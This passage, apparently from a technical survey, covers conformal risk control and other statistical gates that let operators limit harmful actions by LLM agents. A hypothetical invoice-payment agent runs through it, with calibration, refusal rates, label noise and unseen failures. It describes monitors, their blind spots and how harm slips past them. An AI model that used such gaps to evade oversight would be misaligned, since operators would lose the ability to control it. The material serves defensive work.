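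People or automatic checks then label the steps of past runs, and a run counts as failed if any of its steps failed. The CRC rule sets the threshold as before, using complete runs instead of payments. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, because only the complete runs have to be exchangeable.

Opoku and Banahene also prove that checking final answers is not enough. Let A be 1 if the system accepts a run, V be 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, and U be 1 if an earlier step failed. A run fails if either V or U is 1, so its loss is V + (1 − V) × U. Multiplying by A and averaging over runs gives

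E[ A × loss ] = E[ A × V ] + E[ A × (1 − V) × U ].

A guarantee about final answers limits only the first term on the right. Suppose the invoice agent completes 1,000 runs and the system accepts 900. In 10 of the accepted runs, the final report is visibly wrong. In another 60, the report looks fine, but the agent paid a wrong account along the way. The visible failure rate is 1% of all 1,000 runs, and counting the wrong payments raises it to 7%.

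Opoku and Banahene conclude from this that the score has to include the earlier steps. Strictly, though, labels for whole runs are enough for the guarantee. As with payments, a poorer score would only make the system refuse more runs.

### Results for whole runs

The experiments had a target of 8%, and searching and tool use became harder partway through. The table shows how many runs were accepted but failed after the change. The full method also gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones.

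| Test | Final answer only | Whole run | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chain of tools | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Answering questions from retrieved text | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Agent that searches and uses a counting tool | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

In the question-answering test, the improvement did not require more interventions. The whole-run method intervened on 55.0% of runs, compared with 58.8% for the method that checked only final answers. The last test was much harder. Only the full method met the target, and it had to intervene on 86.4% of tasks to do so.

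The 5.5% in that test is an average over all runs, including refused ones. The system accepted only 13.6% of runs, so about 40% of the accepted runs had failed. A user who saw only accepted answers would find the system unreliable, even though it met its 8% target.

These tests used scripted agents and simple tools rather than commercial language models. They show that the calculation works when failures arise early in a run, but they don't show how well anyone can score the steps of a real LLM agent.

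Opoku and Banahene's basic rule accepts or refuses a run only after it is complete. The system can still withhold an answer at that point, but it is too late to stop a payment agent from sending money. Since S can only rise during a run, the gate can instead stop the agent as soon as S passes the threshold. But a wrong payment may already have gone out by then, and the formula would not count it, because it gives every refused run a loss of 0.

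The company can fix this by giving a run a loss of 1 if the agent took any harmful action before the gate stopped it. Raising the threshold lets the agent get further, so this loss can only stay the same or rise, and CRC still applies. But the run has to end at the first refusal, because an agent that carried on might do things it never did in the calibration runs.

Labels can also miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. ToolChain-CRC counts a run as failed only if some step failed. A clerk who checks each payment separately may approve both halves of a split bill, so the clerk has to judge the whole run. Research on such cases is recent. For example, *G-CARB* (2026) uses a risk budget for compositional harm.

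### Agents built from separate parts

A company that buys the stages of an agent from different suppliers may be unable to recalibrate them together. Li shows that it can still limit the failure rate of a whole run by adding up the stages' error budgets, which gives the Bonferroni limit. In the two-stage security agent, each stage produces a conformal prediction set with a 5% error budget. A run fails if either set lacks the right label, so the limit for a run is 10%. The measured failure rate averaged 7.3%.

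To claim that fewer than 10% of runs fail, the operator needs to audit both stages by running them on the same labelled cases and counting the runs in which either failed. Audits of 3,500 cases from one dataset and 1,376 from the other gave an average upper limit of 8.6%. Audits of only 397 and 109 cases gave an average of 12.4%, which is worse than the 10% that Bonferroni gives without an audit. When Li instead combined separate limits for each stage with a limit on how often both fail, the larger audits gave 9.9%.

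The audit's limit also has the advantage of applying to the thresholds the agent actually uses, while the Bonferroni limit holds on average over possible calibration sets.

Li also distinguishes the risk that these theorems control from the escalation rate, the share of runs that the agent hands to a person. Measuring the risk requires the right labels, which nobody has while the agent is working, but the operator can see escalations immediately. An agent might escalate, for example, whenever its prediction set doesn't contain exactly one label. The two rates can be very different. If that agent always listed every possible label, it would never miss the right one, so its risk would be zero, but it would escalate every run.

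Li didn't calculate the escalation rate. It was probably close to the failure rate in these experiments, because nearly every set contained one label or none, and most failures were empty sets. An empty set sends the case to an analyst, so most of these failures would have taken up the analyst's time rather than caused a wrong action. The difference between the two rates matters more at the invoice company, because the gate's log includes only the payments it held back.

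### What the operator can claim

The table shows what the invoice company could claim with a 1% budget about runs of 50 payments. All three claims hold on average, as CRC's guarantees do.

| Unit | What the company can claim | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Account field | In at most 1% of proposed payments, untrusted text changes the account and the gate lets it through | The agent pays the right account twice |
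| Payment | At most 1% of proposed payments are wrong and go out | Up to half of all runs contain a wrong payment |
| Run | At most 1% of runs contain a wrong payment that goes out | A single bad run contains many wrong payments |

A 1% limit on runs is a stronger guarantee than a 1% limit on payments. Suppose every run proposes 50 payments. If at most 1% of runs contain a wrong payment that goes out, then at most 1% of proposed payments can be wrong and go out. But if the 1% limit applies to payments, up to 50% of runs could contain a wrong one that goes out. The run is therefore usually the better unit for an agent that works through long tasks, provided the company can afford to have people check complete runs.

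Even a guarantee for whole runs can hide a rare danger, as with the foreign suppliers. The company could add a separate limit for account fields and execute a payment only if it passes both gates. If the run ends at the first refusal, the second gate can only remove actions that the first would have allowed, so both guarantees still hold. But the agent will complete fewer runs, because either gate can stop it.

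## What does a guarantee cost in refused actions and test data?

To get a guarantee, an operator has to let the system refuse some actions, many of which would have been fine, and have someone check past cases. If an agent's proposals are harmful more often than the guarantee allows, every method has to refuse at least a certain share of them, and a weak risk score can multiply that share. The number of cases to check grows as the allowed rate of harm shrinks. Many companies could check enough cases to show that fewer than one run in a thousand is harmful, but very few could check enough to show that fewer than one in a million is.

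### The fewest cases a gate can refuse

Suppose 24% of a model's outputs are wrong, and the operator wants at most 10% of the outputs it uses to be wrong. Kotte proves how many the gate must refuse by splitting the base risk μ into two parts. Let r be the share of cases the gate refuses. The executed cases may have an average loss of at most α, so they contribute at most α × (1 − r) to μ. The refused cases contribute at most r, because no loss exceeds 1. Therefore

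μ ≤ α × (1 − r) + r, and so r ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

In this example, the minimum refusal rate is 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%. Of 1,000 outputs, 240 are wrong. A gate that refuses 156 of the wrong outputs leaves 84 errors among 844 outputs, just under 10%, while refusing only 155 leaves 85 among 845, just over 10%.

The proof doesn't depend on the score, the calibration set or the method, so the minimum applies even if the gate predicted every outcome perfectly. If the worst possible loss is M, where M is less than 1, the minimum rises to (μ − α) / (M − α), because each refusal removes less harm. The operator can lower it only by accepting more risk or using a better model. When Kotte had models mark the names in a text, one with 3 billion parameters had a base risk of 42%, so the gate would have to refuse at least 35.6% of the time. The 24% used above came from a model with 72 billion parameters.

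A limit on harm per proposed action requires slightly fewer refusals. Refusing 140 wrong outputs per 1,000 proposals leaves 100 wrong ones, so the minimum refusal rate is μ − α, or 14%. The gate reaches this minimum only if its score ranks every wrong output above every right one.

For the invoice company, with a base risk of 3% and a budget of 2%, both minimums are about 1%. But the gate that limited harm per proposed payment held back 10.6% of past payments, and the gate that limited harm per executed payment with 90% confidence held back 42.7%. Nearly all of these payments were held back because the score was imperfect and the calibration set was small.

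### 716 attempts at a guarantee

Kotte also measured how often a guarantee is achievable. The experiment used six openly available models and eight datasets, with tasks such as marking names, answering questions and extracting fields from a document. With up to six scores and four harm budgets from 5% to 20%, this gave 716 configurations. For each one, Kotte looked for a threshold that would keep harm per executed output within the budget, with 90% confidence.

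Three statistical bounds certified 51, 72 and 80 of the 716 configurations. None of the certified thresholds exceeded its risk budget on held-out outputs. Most configurations failed certification because the models were wrong too often. The average base risk was between 33% and 80% on seven of the eight datasets.

The exception was field extraction, at 3.3%, where the gate could often use every output. This task is the most like filling in a tool call, but its loss depends on the share of fields that are wrong. If a payment had three fields and only the account number was wrong, the loss would be only a third.

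The bounds add different safety margins to the observed average loss. Hoeffding's margin, which certified 51, depends only on the number of cases and the confidence level, so it must be wide enough for losses that vary as much as possible. The empirical Bernstein margin, which certified 72, also uses the measured spread of the losses. If 8 of 400 executed outputs are wrong, Hoeffding adds 6.1 percentage points to the observed 2%, and Bernstein adds 3.5.

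The method that certified 80 works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each output in turn that its loss will be below the budget. If the true risk is at or above the budget, the bets are at best fair, and the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. Reaching $10 is therefore good evidence that the risk is within the budget. The gambler can raise the stakes as the evidence improves, which helps when data is scarce. With a tenth of the data for calibration, betting certified 4.2% of configurations, Bernstein 1.9% and Hoeffding 1.1%.

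The ranking changes with looser budgets. With a 30% budget, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 configurations, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. Bernstein certified the fewest because its margin includes an extra term that is large for small samples. A better bound also prevents few refusals. In the 51 configurations that all three certified, the average share of actions refused was 7.6% with Hoeffding and 6.2% with betting.

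### What a weak score adds

AUROC, a common measure of a risk score's quality, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has an AUROC of 0.5.

The table shows how refused actions increase as the score gets worse, again with a base risk of 24% and a budget of 10%. It assumes unlimited calibration data, and that the scores of right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width.

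| AUROC | Refused, with a limit on harm per executed output | Refused, with a limit on harm per proposed output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 15.6% | 14% |
| 0.85 | 31% | 22% |
| 0.70 | 73% | 37% |
| 0.60 | 99% | 48% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 58% |

The number of outputs refused for each one executed rises so steeply because, with a weak score, many of the outputs rated safest are still wrong. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, and a score that identified a large group of very safe cases would require fewer refusals.

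In Kotte's experiments, the best general-purpose score was how often the model gave the same answer when asked ten more times. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.82 across datasets. Combining several scores raised AUROC by only 0.004 on average, and every configuration certified this way could also be certified with a single score.

How many payments to refuse depends on the cost of a check and the cost of an error. If a clerk's check costs $4 and a wrong payment costs $400 on average, checking is worthwhile for any payment with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. Kotte recommends the ratio of these two costs as the budget. But this is the limit for each payment the gate lets through, so the average risk of the executed payments should be lower.

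### How good are the scores for agents?

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested whether such scores can predict that an agent's run will fail. It used five models and four sets of tasks with several rounds of tool calls, including τ²-bench's airline tasks. The table shows the average AUROC for three kinds of score.

| Basis of the score | Average AUROC | Extra work per run |
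|---|---|---|
| Probabilities the model gives to the words of its actions | 0.63 | None |
| The model's own judgment of whether it succeeded | 0.69 | One more model call |
| Agreement with the actions in three repeat runs | 0.71 | Three more runs |

These averages are optimistic because they use whichever score of each kind was best for each model and set of tasks. An operator would have to choose a score beforehand and could pick one that performs much worse. With one model on telecom tasks, averaging the word probabilities over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first step gave 0.23. Of 240 AUROC results for scores based on word probabilities, 91 were below 0.5.

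Bouchard and Chauhan computed every score after the run had ended, so they didn't test whether a gate could have stopped a harmful action in time. Repeating runs is also difficult when an agent's actions have real effects. The invoice company can't pay a supplier three more times to check whether the agent acts consistently, though it could repeat the run with the payment tool disconnected.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) asked agents at each step to estimate their chance of eventual success, and compared these estimates with a baseline that used only the number of steps so far. On simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, the estimates had an AUROC of 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.77 for the step count, and 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.76. On shorter question-answering tasks, the estimates of a much stronger model, Gemini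 3.1 Pro, ranked outcomes better than the step count did.

An operator could turn a score of 0.29 into 0.71 by reversing it, but would first need labelled runs to know that it ranked runs backwards. Labels help less when a score is simply weak. When Lin and colleagues used them to correct the models' stated probabilities, the probabilities became more accurate on average, but the ranking of good and bad runs didn't improve. CRC depends only on the ranking, because it sets its threshold from actual outcomes. To refuse fewer actions, the operator therefore needs new information about each case, such as whether the goods have arrived.

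### How many clean runs a small budget needs

A guarantee needs data even when the score is perfect. The rule from Angelopoulos and colleagues adds one harmful case to the n past cases, so it can't certify a budget below 1/(n + 1), even if no past case was harmful. Rahman and colleagues ran into this limit with their rare credentials.

An operator who wants 95% confidence about one particular agent, and not just CRC's guarantee on average, needs about three times as many cases. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

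(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Limit on harmful runs | Fewest cases for CRC | Clean runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | About 3 million |

These numbers assume no failures during testing. One failure raises the number of runs needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 to about 4,700. The agent also has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails on average once in 3,000 runs has a third of the allowed failure rate, but only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure.

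At 20 payments a day, the invoice company's agent would take 150 working days to make 3,000 payments and about 600 years to make three million.

### Results from life-critical software

Engineers faced this problem long before LLMs, and two papers from 1993 show how severe it is. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. Testing one copy until it fails would take over 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

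Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer knows nothing else about the system, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The observer would have to see it run for a billion hours without failing before giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

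An LLM agent can be easier to test than a flight computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days. An invoice agent also makes few decisions, and a developer could run thousands of copies on simulated mailboxes. But the simulated invoices would have to resemble real ones, and someone would have to judge whether each payment was right. Butler and Finelli warn that judging a program's answer often takes much longer than producing it.

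Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards can understate the risk of harm, because their mistakes may coincide, as they did in Li's two-stage security agent. If an agent makes a harmful proposal once in 1,000 runs and a second model misses one harmful proposal in 1,000, multiplying predicts harm in one run in a million, but this assumes the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Multiplying also saves little testing, because proving that two safeguards almost never fail together takes about as much testing as proving that the whole system almost never fails.

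A good track record doesn't help much either. If a developer's last ten agents all met the target and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a chance of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, of meeting it. Even this assumes that the new agent is similar to the old ones. The developer also can't simply repair a failure and keep the earlier clean runs as evidence, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

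### Who labels the outcomes?

If a clerk needs three minutes to check a payment, 3,000 checks take 150 hours. Three million take 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work. Guarantees for single actions need even more labels than guarantees for runs, and public test sets often don't label single actions. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) could compare its scores only with the final outcomes of runs because τ²-bench doesn't label individual turns.

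An LLM judge is much cheaper than a clerk but makes more mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for them with a small set of cases that have reliable labels as well as the judge's. From these, the operator estimates the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless cases it flags. If the true rate of harm is α, the judge will flag a share

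FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

of all cases. Suppose a judge flags 90% of wrong payments and 5% of right ones. If 1% of payments are wrong, it flags 5.85%, so the company should test whether the flagged share is below 5.85%, not 1%.

When harm is rare, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the judge's measured error rates. If the judge flags 4% of correct payments instead of 5%, a flagged share of 5.85% means about 2.2% of payments are wrong, more than twice the limit. So the company still needs many reliable labels to measure the judge's error rates precisely. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise combines a few expert labels with many from a judge.

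The judge can also abstain. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge searches the web when its uncertainty is above a threshold, and passes the case to a person if its uncertainty is still too high. Human labels are used to set the threshold so that, with high confidence, the judge's error rate on the cases it decides stays within a chosen limit. Like the agent's gate, the judge needs its own calibration set and refuses some cases.

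### When the labels are wrong

Random labelling errors usually make a gate too strict. Suppose 3% of payments are wrong and clerks mislabel 10% of all payments at random. The clerks then mark correct payments as wrong in 9.7% of all cases, and wrong payments as correct in only 0.3%. The base risk appears to be 12.4% instead of 3%, so the gate refuses far more payments than it needs to.

Experiments also show that label errors make systems abstain more often. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, randomly flipping 10% of the calibration labels cut the share of questions answered from 84.9% to 8.5%, while the risk stayed within its limit. *SCOPE* (2026), which calibrates LLM judges that compare pairs of answers, flipped up to 20% of labels. The judges abstained more often, and their true error rate stayed below the 10% limit.

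Real labeling errors are seldom random, though. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) finds that noisy labels typically make conformal prediction more cautious, but describes exceptions in which the noise is adversarial. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that label errors can raise or lower the actual coverage when nothing is assumed about how they arise.

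A clerk is probably more likely to approve a wrong payment that looks normal than to reject a right one. If clerks miss a third of wrong payments, regardless of the payments' risk scores, a 2% limit on the harm they notice allows total harm of up to 3%.

The error is more dangerous when the clerks miss wrong payments that also have low scores. In the company's calibration set, 15 of the 499 payments were wrong, and the gate's threshold was 0.46. Suppose the clerks had missed the five wrong payments with the lowest scores, perhaps because they were duplicates that looked normal. The CRC rule would still allow nine known errors at or below the threshold, so the threshold would rise to 0.93. The gate would then let through 14 of the 15 wrong payments, or 2.8% of all proposals, while the company believed it was within its 2% budget.

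The company can plant payments with known errors among those its clerks check and measure how many the clerks miss, but it can plant only the kinds of error that someone has thought of.

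## Does the guarantee cover failures nobody has seen?

The guarantee covers a new failure if it comes from the same process as the calibration cases and whoever labels outcomes would recognise it as harm. CRC limits how often harm of any kind gets past the gate, so nobody has to predict the causes. But the gate can still miss a particular new failure, and the guarantee can count a disaster as a single error.

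### Counting failures without naming them

Let h₁ be the probability that the next payment is a duplicate and gets past the gate. Let h₂ be the same probability for a misread amount, and so on through every cause of a wrong payment, including causes nobody has thought of. If each wrong payment has one cause, the CRC guarantee is

h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … ≤ α.

The company needs to know only the total, not the separate terms or how many there are.

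A statistical method can estimate the total risk of failure from past cases because every past failure was once new. In the earlier example, there are 1,000 kinds of mistake, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in any payment. Among the first 1,000 payments, about ten go wrong, almost certainly in ten different ways. Rules against all ten kinds would reduce the risk only from 1% to 0.99%. But the ten failures also show that about 1% of payments go wrong, which is still useful to know even though the next failure will almost certainly be of an eleventh kind.

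The guarantee requires the calibration set to come from the same process as future cases. In a normal year, some suppliers merge, change currency or redesign their invoices. If these surprises arrive at a steady rate, a random sample of past payments includes them at about that rate, so the threshold already allows for future ones. But if the company gives the agent a new tool after calibration, the sample contains no failures of that tool, so the threshold doesn't account for them.

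The guarantee can cover a new kind of failure that the gate still lets through, because the gate may score every new kind as safe. If new kinds of failure make up less than 2% of proposals and few familiar failures get through, the company can stay within a 2% budget without catching any new ones.

Methods that have to name what they predict don't have this advantage. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies conformal prediction sets that can list only labels seen before. Such a set is always wrong when the right label is new. In one of the paper's examples, with 100 past cases, half of all new cases have a label not seen before. Sets designed to contain the right label 90% of the time then contain it at most 50% of the time, even though the cases are exchangeable.

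### How likely is a new kind of failure?

The company may still want to know how often to expect a new kind of failure, because that is the risk that would remain even with a perfect rule against every kind it has seen. Statisticians call this the missing mass, the total probability of kinds of event not yet observed.

Suppose clerks check 1,000 runs, each of which handles one invoice, and find 30 failures. They sort the failures into kinds and treat all acceptable runs as one more kind, "fine". Each of twelve kinds of failure occurs exactly once.

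Now consider n past runs together with the next one. The next run shows a new kind exactly when its kind appears only once among all n + 1 runs. Under exchangeability, each of these runs is equally likely to be the next one, so

P(the next run shows a new kind) = E[ kinds that appear once among n + 1 runs ] / (n + 1).

*Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting in language models, uses the same identity for independent draws. The company has only n runs, so it uses the count from those instead:

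missing mass ≈ kinds seen once / n = 12/1,000 = 1.2%.

About 3% of runs fail. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 1.2% of runs fail in a way the company hasn't seen, so rules that prevented every known kind of failure would remove only about three-fifths of the risk.

According to McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, Alan Turing developed the estimate during the Second World War while breaking the German navy's Enigma code. Part of each key was a three-letter sequence from a book, and people tended to pick entries that someone had already used. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current entry had been used before. I. J. Good, who worked with Turing, published the analysis in 1953.

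The estimate depends on how finely the clerks sort failures. If they treat a misread amount as a different kind of failure for each supplier, more kinds will occur only once and the missing mass will rise. The overall failure rate stays at 3% however they sort.

### The first failure after a clean record

If all n past runs were fine, no kind of failure has occurred exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new kind of failure is zero. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns that assuming nothing is missing may be a bad idea.

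Exchangeability gives a better answer. For a first failure to follow n clean runs, exactly one of the n + 1 runs must fail, and it must be the last. A single failure is equally likely to be in any position, so

P(n clean runs, then a failure) ≤ 1/(n + 1).

With 1,000 runs, the formula gives a probability of at most about 0.1% that an agent completes all 1,000 cleanly and then fails. The chance of failure once the clean runs have happened can be higher. An agent that fails 10% of the time would almost never produce 1,000 clean runs, so the whole sequence is very unlikely for that agent. If it did produce them by luck, its next run would still have a 10% chance of failing. For 95% confidence about one particular agent, the upper limit on its failure rate is still about 3/n, or 0.3%.

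Xie and colleagues prove more generally that the probability of seeing at most k kinds exactly once in n runs, and then a new kind on the next run, is at most (k + 1)/(n + 1). For k = 12 and n = 1,000, this is 13/1,001, or about 1.3%. They also prove that no valid test based only on how often each kind has occurred can improve on this bound.

### How precise is the estimate?

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is about 0.61/n in the worst case. With 1,000 runs, the typical error in that case is 2.5 percentage points, twice the estimate. The error is probably much smaller for the invoices, because almost every run is of the same kind.

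Bounds that hold for every distribution are even wider. McAllester and Schapire proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass is at most

G + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n),

where G is the Good-Turing estimate. With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the second term is 29 percentage points, so the company could claim only that new kinds of failure occur in at most 30% of runs. Reducing that term to one point would take about 850,000 runs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a later result by McAllester and Ortiz that leads to a margin of about 16 points, still far too wide.

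The company can get a much tighter limit on unseen kinds of failure by counting all failures together than by estimating the unseen kinds separately. A new kind of failure is still a failure, so new kinds can't be more common than failures overall. With 30 failures in 1,000 independent runs, the exact binomial bound puts the overall failure rate below about 4% with 95% confidence, and the same limit applies to new kinds of failure.

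Neither figure describes the individual unseen failures. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that results about the missing mass apply only to its total. A missing mass of 1.2% could come from thousands of rare mistakes or from a single common one, although a mistake that common would very probably have appeared in 1,000 runs.

### Prediction sets with room for the unknown

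Two papers from 2025 combine conformal prediction with the missing mass. Xie and colleagues add a "joker", which stands for every label not seen so far, to the prediction set. At the invoice company, the possible labels for a payment would be "fine", each known kind of failure, and the joker. The gate would allow the payment only if "fine" were the only label in the set.

The method has to determine when it can safely leave out the joker. Suppose the company reserves one percentage point of its error budget for leaving it out wrongly. The counts alone give 1.3%, which is over that limit, so the set would always include the joker and the gate would never pay. The method can lower this figure by comparing how strange the new payment looks with how strange the 12 failures seen only once looked. If at least three of the 12 looked stranger, the figure falls to 1% or less, and the method drops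 the joker.

Xie and colleagues prove that the sets contain the right label at the promised rate, and that the extra protection has almost no downside if new labels become rare as data accumulates. The sets would also give a clerk some idea of what might be wrong with a payment. But a company that only wants to limit wrong payments can get the same kind of limit from CRC without sorting errors by kind.

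In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) repeatedly ask a language model the same question, one with countless possible answers, and estimate the chance that the right answer has not yet come up. Their method stops asking when another response would reduce that chance too little. If it can't rule out an unseen answer, it adds the label "Everything Else" to its set of answers. They tested the method on question answering, reasoning and extracting information from text, so the unseen items were answers, not harmful actions.

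### Why a novelty detector doesn't close the gap

Another idea is to have software flag any case that looks unlike past ones. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how to attach a guarantee to any such detector. Suppose the company has 499 ordinary payments that the detector did not train on. If A of them look at least as unusual as a new payment, the new payment's p-value is

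p = (A + 1)/500.

The detector raises an alarm when p is at most 5%, meaning no more than 24 of the 499 look as unusual. An ordinary payment triggers a false alarm at most 5% of the time, on average over possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues also show how to limit the expected share of alarms that are false.

Neither guarantee limits how many new failures the detector misses. A detector that gave every payment a random score would keep false alarms to 5%, but would miss 95% of new failures. Even a good detector measures how unusual a payment is, not how harmful. It can therefore miss Thursday's duplicate payment, which looked ordinary, and flag a new supplier's first invoice, which looks unusual even when it is correct.

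Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, do limit misses. Their example is a survey of freshwater insects in which some specimens belong to species missing from the training data. They call these specimens aliens. The method needs a clean sample that contains no aliens and a mixed, unlabelled sample in which a share a are aliens. For any score x,

share of aliens below x = (share of mixed cases below x − (1 − a) × share of clean cases below x) / a.

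For example, suppose 10% of the mixed sample are aliens. If 90% of clean cases and 82% of mixed cases score below 0.6, then the share of aliens below 0.6 is (0.82 − 0.9 × 0.9)/0.1, or 10%. An alarm for every score above 0.6 would therefore catch 90% of aliens, even though nobody has identified any of them.

This requires several assumptions that CRC doesn't. The clean sample must contain no aliens, and the operator must know the share of aliens or an upper limit on it. Future aliens must also come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample, so Liu and colleagues say such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary. The method can catch failures that nobody has noticed, but only if similar failures are already in the mixed sample.

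It also needs a lot of data when aliens are rare. To estimate the detection rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 315,000 cases in each sample if 10% of the mixed sample are aliens, and about 35 million if 1% are. Liu and colleagues found that the method needs less data than this in practice. With 10,000 cases in each synthetic sample and 1% aliens, it caught 93% of aliens against a target of 98%. On six standard datasets, it raised false alarms on 3.6% to 26.9% of ordinary cases. Setting the limit on the share of aliens one percentage point too high could add more than 30 points to the false alarm rate.

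### Harm that the labeller doesn't recognise

CRC doesn't need a list of the causes of failure, but a labeller may use one. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a hospital whose chatbot answers clinical questions. A program checks each answer's dosages, contraindications and guideline citations, and the hospital wants at most 5% of released answers to fail these checks. An answer that misreads the patient's history still counts as correct if it passes all three. Khosravi and Huo state that their guarantee holds only with respect to the checking program, and that other harms need other safeguards.

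If the labeller applies fixed rules, the guarantee again covers only the failures somebody described, although it now limits their rate. A clerk who checks only the account, the amount and the reference will probably approve the payment in the wrong currency, but one who asks whether the company owed the money can recognise a failure that nobody predicted.

An LLM judge doesn't solve this if it sees only what the agent saw. Dip and colleagues tested a judge that reviewed counts from faulty databases without running any extra queries. The share of wrong counts fell slightly, from 74.0% without the judge to 71.7% when it could only give advice and 70.8% when it could block a count. A company that used this judge to label its calibration set would probably record most of these errors as successes.

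### Harm that appears later

Some harm appears only after the clerk has labelled the case. If a fraudster has changed a supplier's bank details, the payment looks fine until the real supplier complains, perhaps two months later. An agent might save a wrong account number in the supplier register in March and cause a wrong payment in June. The March run would enter the calibration set with a loss of 0. In Khosravi and Huo's method, the checking program checks each answer in the round it is given, so harm that appears later would not be counted.

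The company can wait for complaints before it labels cases. If suppliers complain within 90 days, it can use only payments at least 90 days old, and the business may have changed since then. Waiting doesn't help when one run affects another, as with the saved account number. The company would have to trace June's wrong payment back to March's run and correct that run's label. Such links between runs also make exchangeability harder to assume, and Lin and colleagues list conformal guarantees for history-dependent agents as an open problem.

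### A disaster that counts as one error

If the loss can only be 0 or 1, overpaying by $50 counts the same as deleting the company's records. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of LLM agents, reports the same problem with success rates and argues that tests should distinguish a harmless timeout from a catastrophic data leak.

A finer loss helps only if it covers the worst possible outcome. Suppose that outcome costs B dollars, and the company measures each loss as a share of B. Because CRC can't certify a budget below 1/(n + 1), the limit on expected harm can't be lower than

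B/(n + 1) dollars per proposed action.

With 499 past cases and a $5,000 cap on payments, this minimum is $10 per action. If the agent could also do $5 million of damage, the minimum would rise to $10,000, and the company would need 499,999 cases to bring it back to $10. If the company kept $5,000 as the maximum loss in its formula, the minimum would still come out at $10, but the formula would count a $5 million disaster as $5,000.

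An average also doesn't distinguish many small losses from one large one. A thousand errors of $50 each and a single error of $50,000 add the same amount to the total, but only the large one might bankrupt a small company.

### Forecasting rare failures

An operator could try to learn about rare disasters from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by measuring how likely a model is to respond harmfully to each query, instead of only checking whether it did so once. A query that gets a safe answer 99 times in 100 is still evidence of some risk.

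The riskiest queries often follow a regular pattern. As a simplified example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries has at least a 0.1% (10⁻³) chance of producing harm, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1% (10⁻²) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2 in size, and the method assumes it will keep shrinking by the same factor each time the queries become ten times rarer.

| How rare the query is | Chance that it produces harm | Source |
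|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

The real method fits a line to the ten riskiest queries, after a transformation that makes this pattern straight. Jones and colleagues tested it on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the settings they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% underestimated the risk.

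An invoice company could apply the same idea by running each test invoice many times with the payment tool disconnected. The results would help the company judge whether a mistake that never appeared in 1,000 invoices is likely to appear in 100,000. But the company first has to define the behaviour to look for. If it chose anything a clerk would reject, clerks would have to check every run. The method also assumes that test and real queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues checked it only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test.

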